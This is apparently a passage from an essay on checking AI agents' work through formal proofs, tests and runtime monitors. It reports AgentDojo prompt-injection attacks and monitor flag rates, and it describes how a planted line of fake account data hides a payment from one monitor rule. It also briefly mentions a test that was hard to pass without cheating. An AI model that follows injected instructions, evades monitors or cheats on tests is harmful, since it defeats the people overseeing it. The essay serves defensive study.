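The same approach works for software with an exact specification. A compression program, for example, has to return the original file after decompression. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that an AI model converted the compression library zlib to Lean, passed its tests and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Such proofs used to take far more work. Langley recalls that the developers of seL4, a verified operating system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming.

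Most software has only tests, which try selected inputs, so a program that passes may still fail on other inputs. A badly written test can also reject a correct program. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems from real projects, counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions. This can happen if a test requires a particular error message that the problem description doesn't mention.

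Rejecting correct solutions wastes work and makes the accepted solutions less reliable. Suppose agents submit 60 correct and 40 wrong solutions, and the tests accept ten of the wrong ones. If the tests also accept all the correct ones, 14% of accepted solutions are wrong. If they accept only 20 correct ones, a third are wrong. Vaid's faulty test was an extreme case, since almost no solution could pass it without cheating.

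Developers can also combine tests with proofs. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a website, written in Lean, whose official test suites define what it must do. The developer proved only a few of its properties. The post's answer to whether such an app can be correct by construction is "Partly."

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

An agent that sends money or deletes files can do harm before anyone checks its final result. A monitor can check each step and stop the agent before it breaks a rule. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where every violation happens at a definite step and can't be undone by anything the program does later.

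"Never send money to an unknown payee" is a safety property, but "Answer every complaint eventually" is not, because the agent can always still answer later. If the rule sets a 24-hour deadline, a monitor can detect a violation but can't prevent one by stopping the agent, because that would leave the complaint unanswered.

Another kind of rule concerns several possible runs at once. To enforce "public replies must not depend on the secret file" exactly, the monitor would have to compare the agent's reply with what it would have written if the file had been different. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding any public reply after the agent has opened the file, but this would also block harmless replies.

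A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property and the monitor can observe the relevant facts and evaluate the rule. It cannot do this for "never approve a dangerous server change", even though that rule is a safety property.

### Runtime rules for agents

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules on recorded runs. Many of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and documents that an agent reads. Five general rules required approval before risky actions such as deleting data, paying money or sending information out. A program replayed the runs and recorded which ones broke a rule.

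Across 22 sets of runs, each by one model without added defenses, the rules flagged 48% to 92% of successful attacks and 17% to 35% of benign runs. They flagged benign runs mainly because AgentDojo gives the agent one message from the user and no later chance to ask for approval, so the rules flagged every risky kind of action, including those users had requested. On banking tasks with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, they flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of benign runs.

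A more specific rule used the origin of the payee. It raised an alarm only if the recipient of a transfer had not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. This rule reduced alarms on benign banking runs in 20 of the 22 directories and left them unchanged in the other two. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, with only the rule about payments switched on:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | Flagged attacks that one planted line can hide |
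|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every payment | 79% | 44% | not applicable |
| Flag payments to unknown payees | 70% | 24% | 94% |
| Same, but trust only answers to the agent's own lookups | 70% | 24% | 0% |

The benign figures come from only 25 runs, so 44% is eleven runs and 24% is six. An attacker can get around the second rule, as the last column shows, by planting a line of text that looks like account data and contains the attacker's account number. The third rule prevents this by requiring that the payee information come from a lookup the agent made. It would still fail if the attacker controlled the bank's lookup tool.

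The replay could not show how an agent would react to being stopped. Of all successful attacks on GPT-4o, the general rules flagged 52% before the final harmful action and another 18% at that action, so a live monitor might have prevented many of them.

Kekatos and colleagues also ran the general rules on 483 attacks from another benchmark, STAC, using four monitors, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. All four flagged the same 347 attacks and missed the other 136. The monitors had applied the rules correctly, but the missed attacks ended in actions that the rules did not cover.

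### Which tasks can be checked

How much a check can guarantee depends on how much of the desired result people can specify:

| What people can specify | Examples | What a check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The full result | A formal theorem, a greatest common divisor, lossless compression | The result is correct, whoever produced it |
| Some properties of the result | A website with a test suite, a payment to a known payee | The result has these properties but may be wrong in other ways |
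| Neither | Whether a server change is wise, whether a research proposal is good | Nothing beyond the form of the answer |

For the last group, people can still ask judges to apply written principles, but the judges' verdicts are then opinions that may differ.

One objection is that the hardest and most important parts of a task tend to fall into the last group. A program can check that a payment goes to a known supplier, but not whether the company should have bought the goods. Even the Riemann proof depended on people's judgment that the formal statement was the right one.

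One reply is that dividing a task into parts can move some of them into the other groups. Take the request to give a backup job write access to the production database. "Is this safe?" has no test, but engineers can replace part of the question with conditions that do:

- The job can write only to its own table, which the database's access control can enforce.
- Its access expires after an hour, which a monitor can enforce.
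- The backup works, which a program can test by restoring it on another machine and comparing the data.

An agent that approves the request after reading only its title can then do less damage, because the job cannot overwrite customer records. The conditions don't show whether the company needs the job, and they may not cover every danger. A job that meets all three can still fill the disk and bring the database down. Lean's kernel checks that the parts of a proof together imply the theorem, but the engineers have to judge for themselves whether the three conditions are enough to make the backup job safe.
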